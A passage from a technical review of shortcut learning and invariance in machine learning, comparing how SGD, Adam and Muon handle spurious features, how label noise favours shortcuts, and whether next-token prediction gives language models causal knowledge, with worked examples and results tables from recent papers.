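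| Contradicting examples | Margin at the balance point | Further steps until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 340 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 370 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 530 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1,690 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 11,400 |

In this idealised model, XOR eventually overtakes the shortcut at any fixed ρ, but this takes a very long time when examples that contradict the shortcut are rare. The simulations, with 100 coordinates and batches of 5,000, broadly agree. When the correlation is weak enough, the shortcut weights rise and then fall, and several units learn XOR around step 500. The network can end up classifying both groups perfectly.

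Even when the network learns XOR, it keeps the shortcut. Its units separate into two groups, one that responds to XOR and one that responds to the shortcut, and the XOR group is larger when the correlation is weaker. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that a known remedy, retraining only the output weights on balanced data, works because it can strengthen the existing XOR units without having to create them. Good accuracy on examples that contradict the shortcut therefore does not show that a network has discarded it. The evidence for separate groups comes from the simulations, since the theorem covers only the case in which the network does not learn XOR.

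### Does the optimiser matter?

*The Rich and the Simple* includes a similar task in which Adam discards much of the shortcut and SGD retains it. Each input has 50 bits. Eight of them determine the label through the sign of

x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₈,

and one other bit agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time. To see what a trained network had learned, the experimenters retrained its last layer to predict either the core rule or the spurious bit, then measured the correlation with the right answer. They compared the optimisers at similar training losses.

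| | Test accuracy | Core correlation | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 89.58% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Adam | 97.87% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

With both optimisers, the network learned to rely on the spurious bit early in training. It soon lost most of that reliance with Adam, but with SGD it kept relying on the bit while gradually learning part of the core rule. By the end of training, the spurious correlation had fallen to 0.20 with Adam and was 0.81 with SGD.

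The size of the gap depends on the initial weights. Of the four initialisations tested, the table shows the one that gave SGD its lowest core correlation. With the default initialisation of a common software library, SGD's core and spurious correlations were 0.75 and 0.54, against 0.84 and 0.42 for Adam. Adam's gains on standard benchmarks also vary. It raised worst-group accuracy only from 71.95 to 73.44 per cent on Waterbirds and from 67.64 to 68.19 on CelebA. The gain on CivilComments was much larger, from 43.72 to 69.64, but average accuracy also rose by almost 11 points, so SGD may have trained that language model poorly. On images that pair digits with vehicles, SGD started from a step size of 0.001, and larger steps alone can reduce reliance on shortcuts.

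The explanation in *The Rich and the Simple* is that Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as weights with large ones, and the easy feature has less of a head start. The paper proves that, for a two-layer network and a simplified loss, gradient descent learns a linear rule while a simplified Adam learns a more accurate nonlinear one. The theorems do not explain why Adam later forgets the shortcut.

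Learning features at more equal speeds can also backfire. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, an optimiser that makes the update to a weight matrix equally large in every direction in which the gradient acts. In a linear network, gradient descent learns strong components first, much as in matrix sensing. A simplified Muon learns all components at the same speed. A component of strength s takes time proportional to √s to learn, so the weak ones are completed first.

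One experiment compared SGD, Muon and Adam on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on digits without it, because the digit was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. As the pixel became brighter, Muon's peak accuracy overtook SGD's. SGD also came to use the pixel later in training, so a user would need to know when to stop to get the peak accuracy.

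SGD therefore has no general preference for shortcuts or for invariance. The running example suggests that the recovery theorem would not extend to Adam. The suppression of q depends on updates proportional to q, and Adam cancels that proportionality by dividing by the recent gradient magnitude. By a rough calculation, as long as q is well above the step size, Adam raises it by about η/√26, or 0.2η, per step on average, while p rises by about η. When p reaches 1, q is near 0.2 and still rising, even with single-environment batches. Adam, which drops the shortcut in the 50-bit task, would thus learn a spurious signal here that SGD with large enough steps suppresses.

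### Label noise

Wrong labels make a shortcut more attractive even when they are wrong at random. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, measured this on Coloured MNIST. Colour agrees with the label in 90 per cent of the images in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment. They gave a share ν of the training images wrong labels and obtained these test accuracies:

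| Method | ν = 0 | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 97.1 | 77.8 | 39.5 |
| Fish | 97.2 | 78.8 | 37.7 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 96.8 | 86.5 | 73.2 |

The last figure for invariant risk minimisation has a standard error of 9.1 points, but the advantage is still clear. Fish, which takes separate steps in each environment, gave no protection.

Qiao and Low explain the effect by counting the examples that a network must memorise. Among n training examples, a rule based on the invariant feature is wrong only on the νn mislabelled ones. A rule based on the shortcut is wrong on n(ρ + (1 − 2ρ)ν). The invariant rule therefore saves the network

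nρ(1 − 2ν)

memorised examples. For 1,000 images with ρ = 0.15, as in the two environments combined, noise of 25 per cent reduces this saving from 150 to 75. Gradient descent in over-parameterised linear models favours solutions with small weights, and both memorisation and the invariant feature require weight. If the invariant feature needs more weight than the shortcut by at least the saving times the cost of memorising one example, the shortcut solution is the smaller of the two.

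This comparison involves only the two pure rules, and Qiao and Low note that a mixture may be smaller than either. In the formula, the saving grows with n, which fits their finding that more data reduces the harm in a synthetic version of the problem. On the coloured digits at ν = 0.25, pooled training memorised 74.5 per cent of the wrong labels, against 26.8 per cent for invariant risk minimisation. The penalty in invariant risk minimisation discourages overconfident outputs, which makes isolated examples hard to memorise. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from resisting noise rather than from comparing environments.

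That advantage did not carry over to photographs. On a two-environment version of Waterbirds, 10 per cent noise lowered worst-group accuracy from 81.5 to 64.6 per cent for pooled training and from 78.5 to 63.3 per cent for invariant risk minimisation. Qiao and Low point out that the two environments hardly differ, and that pretraining and early stopping leave less time for memorisation.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a label-correction method designed for this problem loses much of its benefit when the noise is concentrated in minority groups. The formula above suggests why such noise is harmful. A wrong label on an agreeing example is an error for both rules, so only noise among the nρ contradicting examples reduces the saving. If 50 of 1,000 examples contradict the shortcut and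 25 of those have wrong labels, each rule is wrong on 25 examples, so the invariant rule has no advantage even though only 2.5 per cent of all labels are wrong.

Clean reference data, which ordinary SGD lacks, can limit the damage from wrong labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set with reliable group labels to weight the other examples. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40 per cent of the labels outside that set were wrong.

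### What separates these cases from the favourable ones?

The clearest difference is whether the spurious relation reverses during training. At moderate step sizes, a small q can shrink only in steps where the strength ξ is negative. For a shortcut in a classification task, a comparable measure of strength is the share of agreeing examples minus the share of contradicting ones:

| Case | Mean strength | Standard deviation | Does it reverse? | Outcome |
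|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, one environment per batch | 1 | 5 | Yes | Large enough steps suppress the spurious signal |
| Random batches of 8, 5% contradicting | 0.9 | 0.15 | Almost never | Less reliance than with large batches |
| Coloured digits, one environment per batch | 0.7 | 0.1 | No | With noisy labels, Fish does no better than pooled training |
| XOR simulation, batches of 5,000, 10% contradicting | 0.8 | 0.0085 | No | The network learns the shortcut first |

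In the two coloured-digit environments, the strengths are 0.8 and 0.6. Both would make q grow at every step size, so the one-coordinate model would lead us to expect Fish to fail on this task, as it does. Fish's earlier success came on a task where the colours changed completely from one environment to the next. When a shortcut is only less reliable in some environments, something else must counteract it, such as the errors on examples that contradict it.

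Making the spurious feature easier to learn can either speed up its growth or help SGD suppress it. If its input is κ times as large, each step multiplies a small q by 1 + ηκξ instead of 1 + ηξ. When the feature's relation to the outcome is steady, q grows faster and gets a longer head start. But when the strength of that relation switches between −4 and 6, the step size needed for suppression falls from 1/12 to 1/(12κ), because the larger input amplifies the swings as well as the mean. An easily learned spurious feature is therefore most likely to be a problem when its relation to the outcome is stable throughout training.

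The outcome also depends on how well the invariant feature predicts the label. In the XOR task it determines every label, so the examples that contradict the shortcut keep pushing the network toward it, however slowly. Flipping some labels after the data have been generated weakens that push but leaves the invariant feature the better predictor. With 25 per cent noise and ρ = 0.15, the invariant feature matches the recorded label in 75 per cent of cases and the shortcut in 67.5. The original Coloured MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues is harder because colour is assigned from the recorded label, including its errors. Shape then matches the label in 75 per cent of the training images and colour in 85. The pooled loss therefore favours colour, and unlike in the XOR task, neither more data nor longer training would stop pooled SGD from relying on it.

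## Why can training on prediction alone yield causal-looking regularities?

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, yet they answer many questions about causes correctly. In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, Xu and colleagues attributed causal knowledge in language models to the combination of varied data, stochastic training and over-parameterisation. The published title and abstract claim only invariance, but the body makes the weaker suggestion that the result may explain why some trained models make robust "and even causal" predictions. Xu and colleagues already doubted in the first version that over-parameterisation was necessary, although in one of their simulations a randomly initialised model without spare parameters failed to learn invariance.

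Three other explanations do not depend on how SGD moves through the parameters. The data may be varied enough that the best predictor is also a causal one, the text may already contain statements of what causes what, or a causal model may be the most compact way to fit the data.

### Do language models train as the theorem requires?

The recovery theorem assumes that each training step uses data from a single environment. The first version defended this assumption by saying that each batch in language-model training comes from one article. But developers usually shuffle their documents, pack them into sequences of a few thousand tokens and put hundreds or thousands of sequences into each batch. Even if each processor handles a single article, the processors average their gradients before updating the parameters, so each update still uses many articles.

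This averaging removes the swings that suppress a spurious signal. In the running example, mixing eight independent draws per batch left almost no step size that works, and a language-model batch mixes far more documents.

Even if each batch came from a single article, it would probably be too small for the theorem to apply. The theorem's batch size grows at least in proportion to d in a model with d² parameters. For a billion parameters, d would be about 32,000, and a 1,000-token article supplies far fewer examples than that.

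Language models are also trained with a different optimiser. Pietsch (2026) notes in *Words as Difference Makers* that their training mainly uses procedures such as AdamW, a variant of Adam. In the one-coordinate model, Adam lets the varying signal grow even when each batch comes from a single environment.

Random differences between batches could still reduce reliance on shortcuts a little, but that benefit may depend on repeated passes through the data, and language models train on most of their text only once. Suppression by switching is therefore an unlikely source of causal knowledge in language models. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same text, one with single-source batches and one with mixed batches, and comparing their answers to causal questions.

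### Can variety alone make the best predictor causal?

Variety among the training sources can be enough to remove a spurious signal, without any effect from how the data are batched. Pooled training keeps the signal in the running example because its strengths, −4 and 6, have a mean of 1. If they were −5 and 5, the mean would be zero, and the associational predictor would be the same as the invariant one. Or suppose each of 10,000 sources has its own spurious strength, drawn independently with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The average strength then has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the best single predictor for the pooled data gives the signal almost no weight. If the strengths are drawn with a nonzero mean, however, adding sources only brings their average closer to that mean, and the predictor still uses the signal.

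This argument assumes that the model can't tell the sources apart, but a language model often can from their style and topic. In the running example, a predictor that recognises the environment can set the spurious weight to −4 or 6 to match it and make no errors, which neither the associational nor the invariant predictor can do. Training on prediction therefore rewards learning the relations specific to each source as well as the shared ones.

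Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, prove a related result for data with a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause of the features and the outcome, whose distribution changes between environments. *When Shifts Happen*, their later conference presentation, gives it in terms of mutual information, written I. If φ(X) is the model's representation of the features, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment, then

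I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ).

The first term on the right measures how much information the representation contains about the outcome within environments, and the second measures how much of that information the final prediction does not use. Good prediction therefore requires information that is useful within each environment, whether or not its relation to the outcome is the same in all of them.

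Recognising which environment the data came from can reveal a causal relation that pooling hides. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rises with X in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards because the hidden confounder shifts between environments. Invariant risk minimisation also gets the direction wrong. Adding summary statistics of each environment, such as the mean of X, recovers the upward slope.

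Pietsch argues that language models learn causal structure much as experimenters do, by a logic of difference-making. An experimenter changes one circumstance, holds the others fixed and observes whether the result changes. Text from a very wide range of contexts contains many such variations, and a model learns from them which words make a difference to what follows. Pietsch adds that the learned structure matches the world only if the texts are adequately chosen.

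That condition is hard to meet because variation in text is rarely controlled. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give an example in which the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. This is probably because able students finish sooner, and more records of the same kind would only confirm the misleading association. Lange and Kording stress that more data does not solve this problem. Learners need either an intervention (or a natural event that resembles one) or prior knowledge of which causal models are plausible.

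A model may also appear to succeed in new environments because its training data already covered them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that web-scale image datasets include so many styles that a supposedly new test environment may already be among them. A model can then do well there without having learned anything that would carry over to a truly new one.

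### Causal knowledge already in the text

Text contains both things that Lange and Kording say are needed, because writers report experiments and their results and also state causal conclusions outright. A model needs only an association between words to complete "smoking causes lung" with "cancer", but that association comes from a conclusion that researchers reached by other means. Lange and Kording list explanation in language among the ways people acquire causal knowledge from each other.

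The simplest explanation for a model's knowledge of familiar causal facts is that people have described them in its training text. This explanation requires neither invariance nor any special property of SGD, and it applies to shuffled data. If it is correct, models should do best on causal questions that people have written about and worse on systems nobody has described. It does not explain causal structure learned from records that contain no explanations.

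### Compactness and a model trained on game moves

Lists of moves in a board game are such records. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) studied two GPT models, a kind of transformer, that other researchers had trained to predict the next move. One was trained on about 132,000 games of Othello, the other on about 2.9 million games of chess. The training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that a causal model of the game may be more compact than a catalogue of surface statistics, and that training may therefore favour it.

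They looked for causal structure in the last attention layer, where the model combines information from earlier moves. Entry (i, j) of its attention matrix A is the weight that move i gives to move j. In a linear causal model with direct effects G and independent noise U, the variables are X = (I − G)⁻¹U. Rohekar and colleagues set

D⁻¹A = (I − G)⁻¹,

where D is the diagonal of A. They then multiply D⁻¹A by its transpose to get a covariance matrix, test which moves are independent of each other given other moves, and build a causal graph for each game. In one Othello opening, the graph correctly shows that the third move depends on the first but not on the second, because the first move flipped a disc that made the third possible.

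A confidence score measures how clear the structure is. It equals the entropy (spread) of the p-values that indicate independence minus the entropy of those that indicate dependence. In a clear structure, the first group is spread evenly and the second is close to zero, so the score is high.

The training games came from people trying to win, whereas the test games were random sequences of legal moves, which follow the rules but lack the strategic patterns. The Othello model still chose a legal next move 95 per cent of the time on average, and 88 per cent of the time after 15 moves. In both games, the model was more likely to choose a legal move when the confidence score was high. For Othello, the difference in score between legal and illegal choices was statistically significant after 15 to 22 moves, whereas raw attention weights showed a significant difference at only one of the lengths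 tested. Removing the attention heads (parallel parts of the layer) with the lowest scores did less damage than removing those with the highest.

The head-removal experiment suggests that the model uses the structure, but the causal reading of attention is an assumption. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that attention captures associations, which imply causal relations only under further conditions. They did not change a move in a game and check whether the graph predicted the consequences.

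Games are also an unusually favourable case because the record lists every earlier move and those moves determine the board, so no hidden confounder can distort the relation between past moves and legal ones. The causal rule is therefore also the best predictor of legality. This fits both the varied-data and compactness explanations, and the study does not distinguish between them.

Choosing compact models does not generally favor causal predictors. In the two-hospital example, using the bill as a predictor alongside severity cuts the squared error sixteenfold. With a standard Gaussian code, that saves ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits per patient, and the total saving soon exceeds the bits needed to describe the extra coefficient.

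### A stable effect of the outcome

Invariance does not rule out the bill either. Suppose that a hundred hospitals bill in the same way and differ only in how severe their patients' illnesses are. The noise in the length of stay has variance 10 and the noise in the bill has variance 1. In every hospital, the best prediction from severity X₁ and the bill X₂ is

(X₁ + 10X₂)/11,

with a remaining variance of 10/11. The whole conditional distribution of the stay is the same everywhere, so the two features together meet even the strict definition of invariance, although the bill is an effect of the stay. A thousand more hospitals of this kind would not reveal the problem.

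The table gives the squared error in a new hospital. The variance of severity is 10 except in the first row.

| New hospital | Severity and bill | Severity only |
|---|---|---|
| Severity has variance 40 | 0.91 | 10 |
| The daily rate is twice as high | 15.8 | 10 |
| Care is free | 18.3 | 10 |

To show that the bill is an unreliable predictor, the environments must differ in how the stay determines the bill. Hospitals that charge different rates, charge flat fees or provide free care would supply this variation, as would an experiment that assigned bills at random. A change in the noise in the stay would also alter the coefficients, but then the relationship between severity and the stay would no longer be strictly invariant either.

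Invariant causal prediction handles this case correctly because it returns only severity, the feature common to both invariant sets. SGD does not compare the sets, and switching between environments does not suppress a signal that is stable across them.

Keeping such a feature can be sensible. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from its causes and symptoms in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom looks different in the two populations, but a second may be stable. If the second symptom is stable, a model that uses it along with the causes is still invariant and can predict better than a model that uses the causes alone.

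### Does prediction favour the wrong variables?

A predictive model may also represent variables other than the ones its users care about. Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, divides a changing system into a part of interest, s, and everything else, e. (Liu calls e the environment, but it consists of variables in the same system, not a source of data.) An encoder compresses the state into one number, y = w₁s + w₂e, with w₁² + w₂² = 1, and the model predicts the next value of y from the current one. The lowest possible squared error is

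R = Var(y) · (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between successive values of y.

Liu's theorem states that in some stable systems every linear encoder with the lowest error gives more weight to e than to s. A larger class of models that includes the linear encoders cannot have a higher minimum error, so added capacity cannot make the encoder based on s alone optimal.

The formula also shows that an encoder can make R small by producing a y that hardly varies, which is a weakness in the objective. Let s and e be independent noise with variances 1 and 0.1. Neither is predictable, but the best encoder uses only e, and this case is enough to prove the theorem.

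In Liu's more elaborate worked example, the error is 0.174 for s alone, 0.100 for e alone and 0.074 for the best mixture. The mixture has weights of about 0.72 on s and 0.69 on e, so e falls just short of the dominance that the theorem describes. The two parts almost cancel, and the mixture's error is low because its variance is small, not because it is predictable. The current value of y explains less than 1 per cent of the variance of the next. The example still supports a milder version of the claim, since e is more predictable than s relative to its own variance, with 4 per cent unexplained against 7.5 per cent for s.

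In a larger experiment, Liu trained 2,695 small networks on systems of this kind and measured the share of each encoder's sensitivity that went to s. The average share was 0.49, and only 2.5 per cent of the configurations exceeded 0.70. On average, then, the networks responded about equally to both parts, which does not support the summary that they track e instead of s.

The nonlinear test used an oscillator pushed by a slowly varying random force. Liu trained small recurrent networks on 100 tasks. Unconstrained networks predicted both the oscillator and the force, while grounded networks predicted only the oscillator. The force dominated the internal representation in 55 per cent of the unconstrained tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 41 to 68) and in 24 per cent of the grounded ones (15 to 38). When Liu made the force noisier and faster to decay, the median error rose to 1.82 times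 its former level in the unconstrained networks and stayed at 1.00 times in the grounded ones.

The difference is clear, but it is partly built into the design, because training a network to predict the force encourages it to represent the force. If the reported error includes the error on the force, some of the increase also comes from the force becoming harder to predict. The force is also a cause of the oscillator's motion, so a representation is not less causal just because the force dominates it. Liu cites this causal role to explain why grounding does not reduce the 24 per cent to zero.

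The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a loss on everything observable does not distinguish the parts that matter. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) makes this point about world models, which predict the future state of their surroundings for use in planning. Their training favors predictable information, even if it is irrelevant to the effects of an agent's actions. As a remedy, the paper proposes tying changes in the representation to the agent's actions.

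Liu also warns against judging predictive training by the performance of finished chatbots. Developers train these models further with human feedback and with tasks whose answers they can check. A chatbot's correct answer to a causal question may result partly from that later training.

### Do causal features predict better in new environments?

The main practical argument for causal features is that they should keep working where other features fail. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research to sort each task's features. The strict set contains features that almost certainly affect the outcome, with no plausible effect in the other direction. A broader set of "arguably causal" features also includes those whose relation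 to the outcome is uncertain or runs both ways. For diabetes, the strict set includes education and former smoking, the broader set adds obesity, and hypertension is classed as an effect of the disease.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments, up to statistical error. Models with only the strict set of causal features often did little more than predict the most common label. Five tasks had features that were effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks they tried it on.

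They take this as evidence that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in such data, not as a refutation of the theory. They also offer a possible reason for the result. If environments differ only in how common each kind of case is, the same classifier is best in all of them. The hundred hospitals with different patients and the same billing rule are a similar case for regression, where using the bill only improves prediction.

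Critics have questioned both the features and the environments. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) observe that many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relations to the outcome. The labels may be wrong, or hidden confounders may disturb the relations. Many non-causal features, by contrast, hardly shifted.

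Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the outcome is

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise.

Here x is the causal feature, r contains the others, and s is 1 in training. With s = 1 in the test data, using all the features is better. With s = −1, using x alone is better. If the features are independent, the excess error is proportional to (1 − s)² for the full model and to s² for the model with x alone, so the causal feature wins once s falls below one half. A modest weakening of the other relations is not enough. (In the equation as written, r also helps to produce y, so the simulation is really about stable and unstable features.)

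The choice of test environments matters for the same reason. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that ordinary training performs best on many benchmarks because their spurious relations do not shift harmfully. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that averaging over varied test examples can hide groups for which such relations are harmful.

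Reddy and colleagues accept the finding of Nastl and Hardt and attribute it to hidden confounders. A feature that is not itself a cause can carry information about a missing one. Their conference presentation gives these accuracies in new environments:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
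| Training for the worst group | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| Penalty on differences in risk | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

Most of the improvement comes from the step to arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features changes accuracy by less than two points and lowers it for three of the five methods. The strict set therefore probably does badly mainly because it leaves out too much. In the two intensive-care tasks of Nastl and Hardt, for example, that set contains 5 of 7,491 features.

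Kostin and colleagues study how much causal knowledge helps when there is plenty of data from old environments but only a few labelled examples from the new one. In their linear model, causal knowledge supplies a short list of feature sets that may be invariant. They fit a predictor for each set on the old data, then use the new examples to choose among the predictors. If the best predictor's error in the new environment is lower than every other candidate's by at least Δ, choosing it from K candidates takes on the order of log(K)/Δ labelled examples, provided that the old data are plentiful and the features have not shifted too far.

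Larger changes between environments tend to produce larger values of Δ, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new environment differs greatly from the old ones. In the hospital example, the two candidates' errors differ by about 9 if the billing rule is unchanged and by about 8 in the other direction if care is free, so a few patient records should be enough to choose between them. When Δ is much smaller than one over the number of new examples, Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably pick the better of two candidates, even with unlimited old data, although the wrong choice then adds little error.
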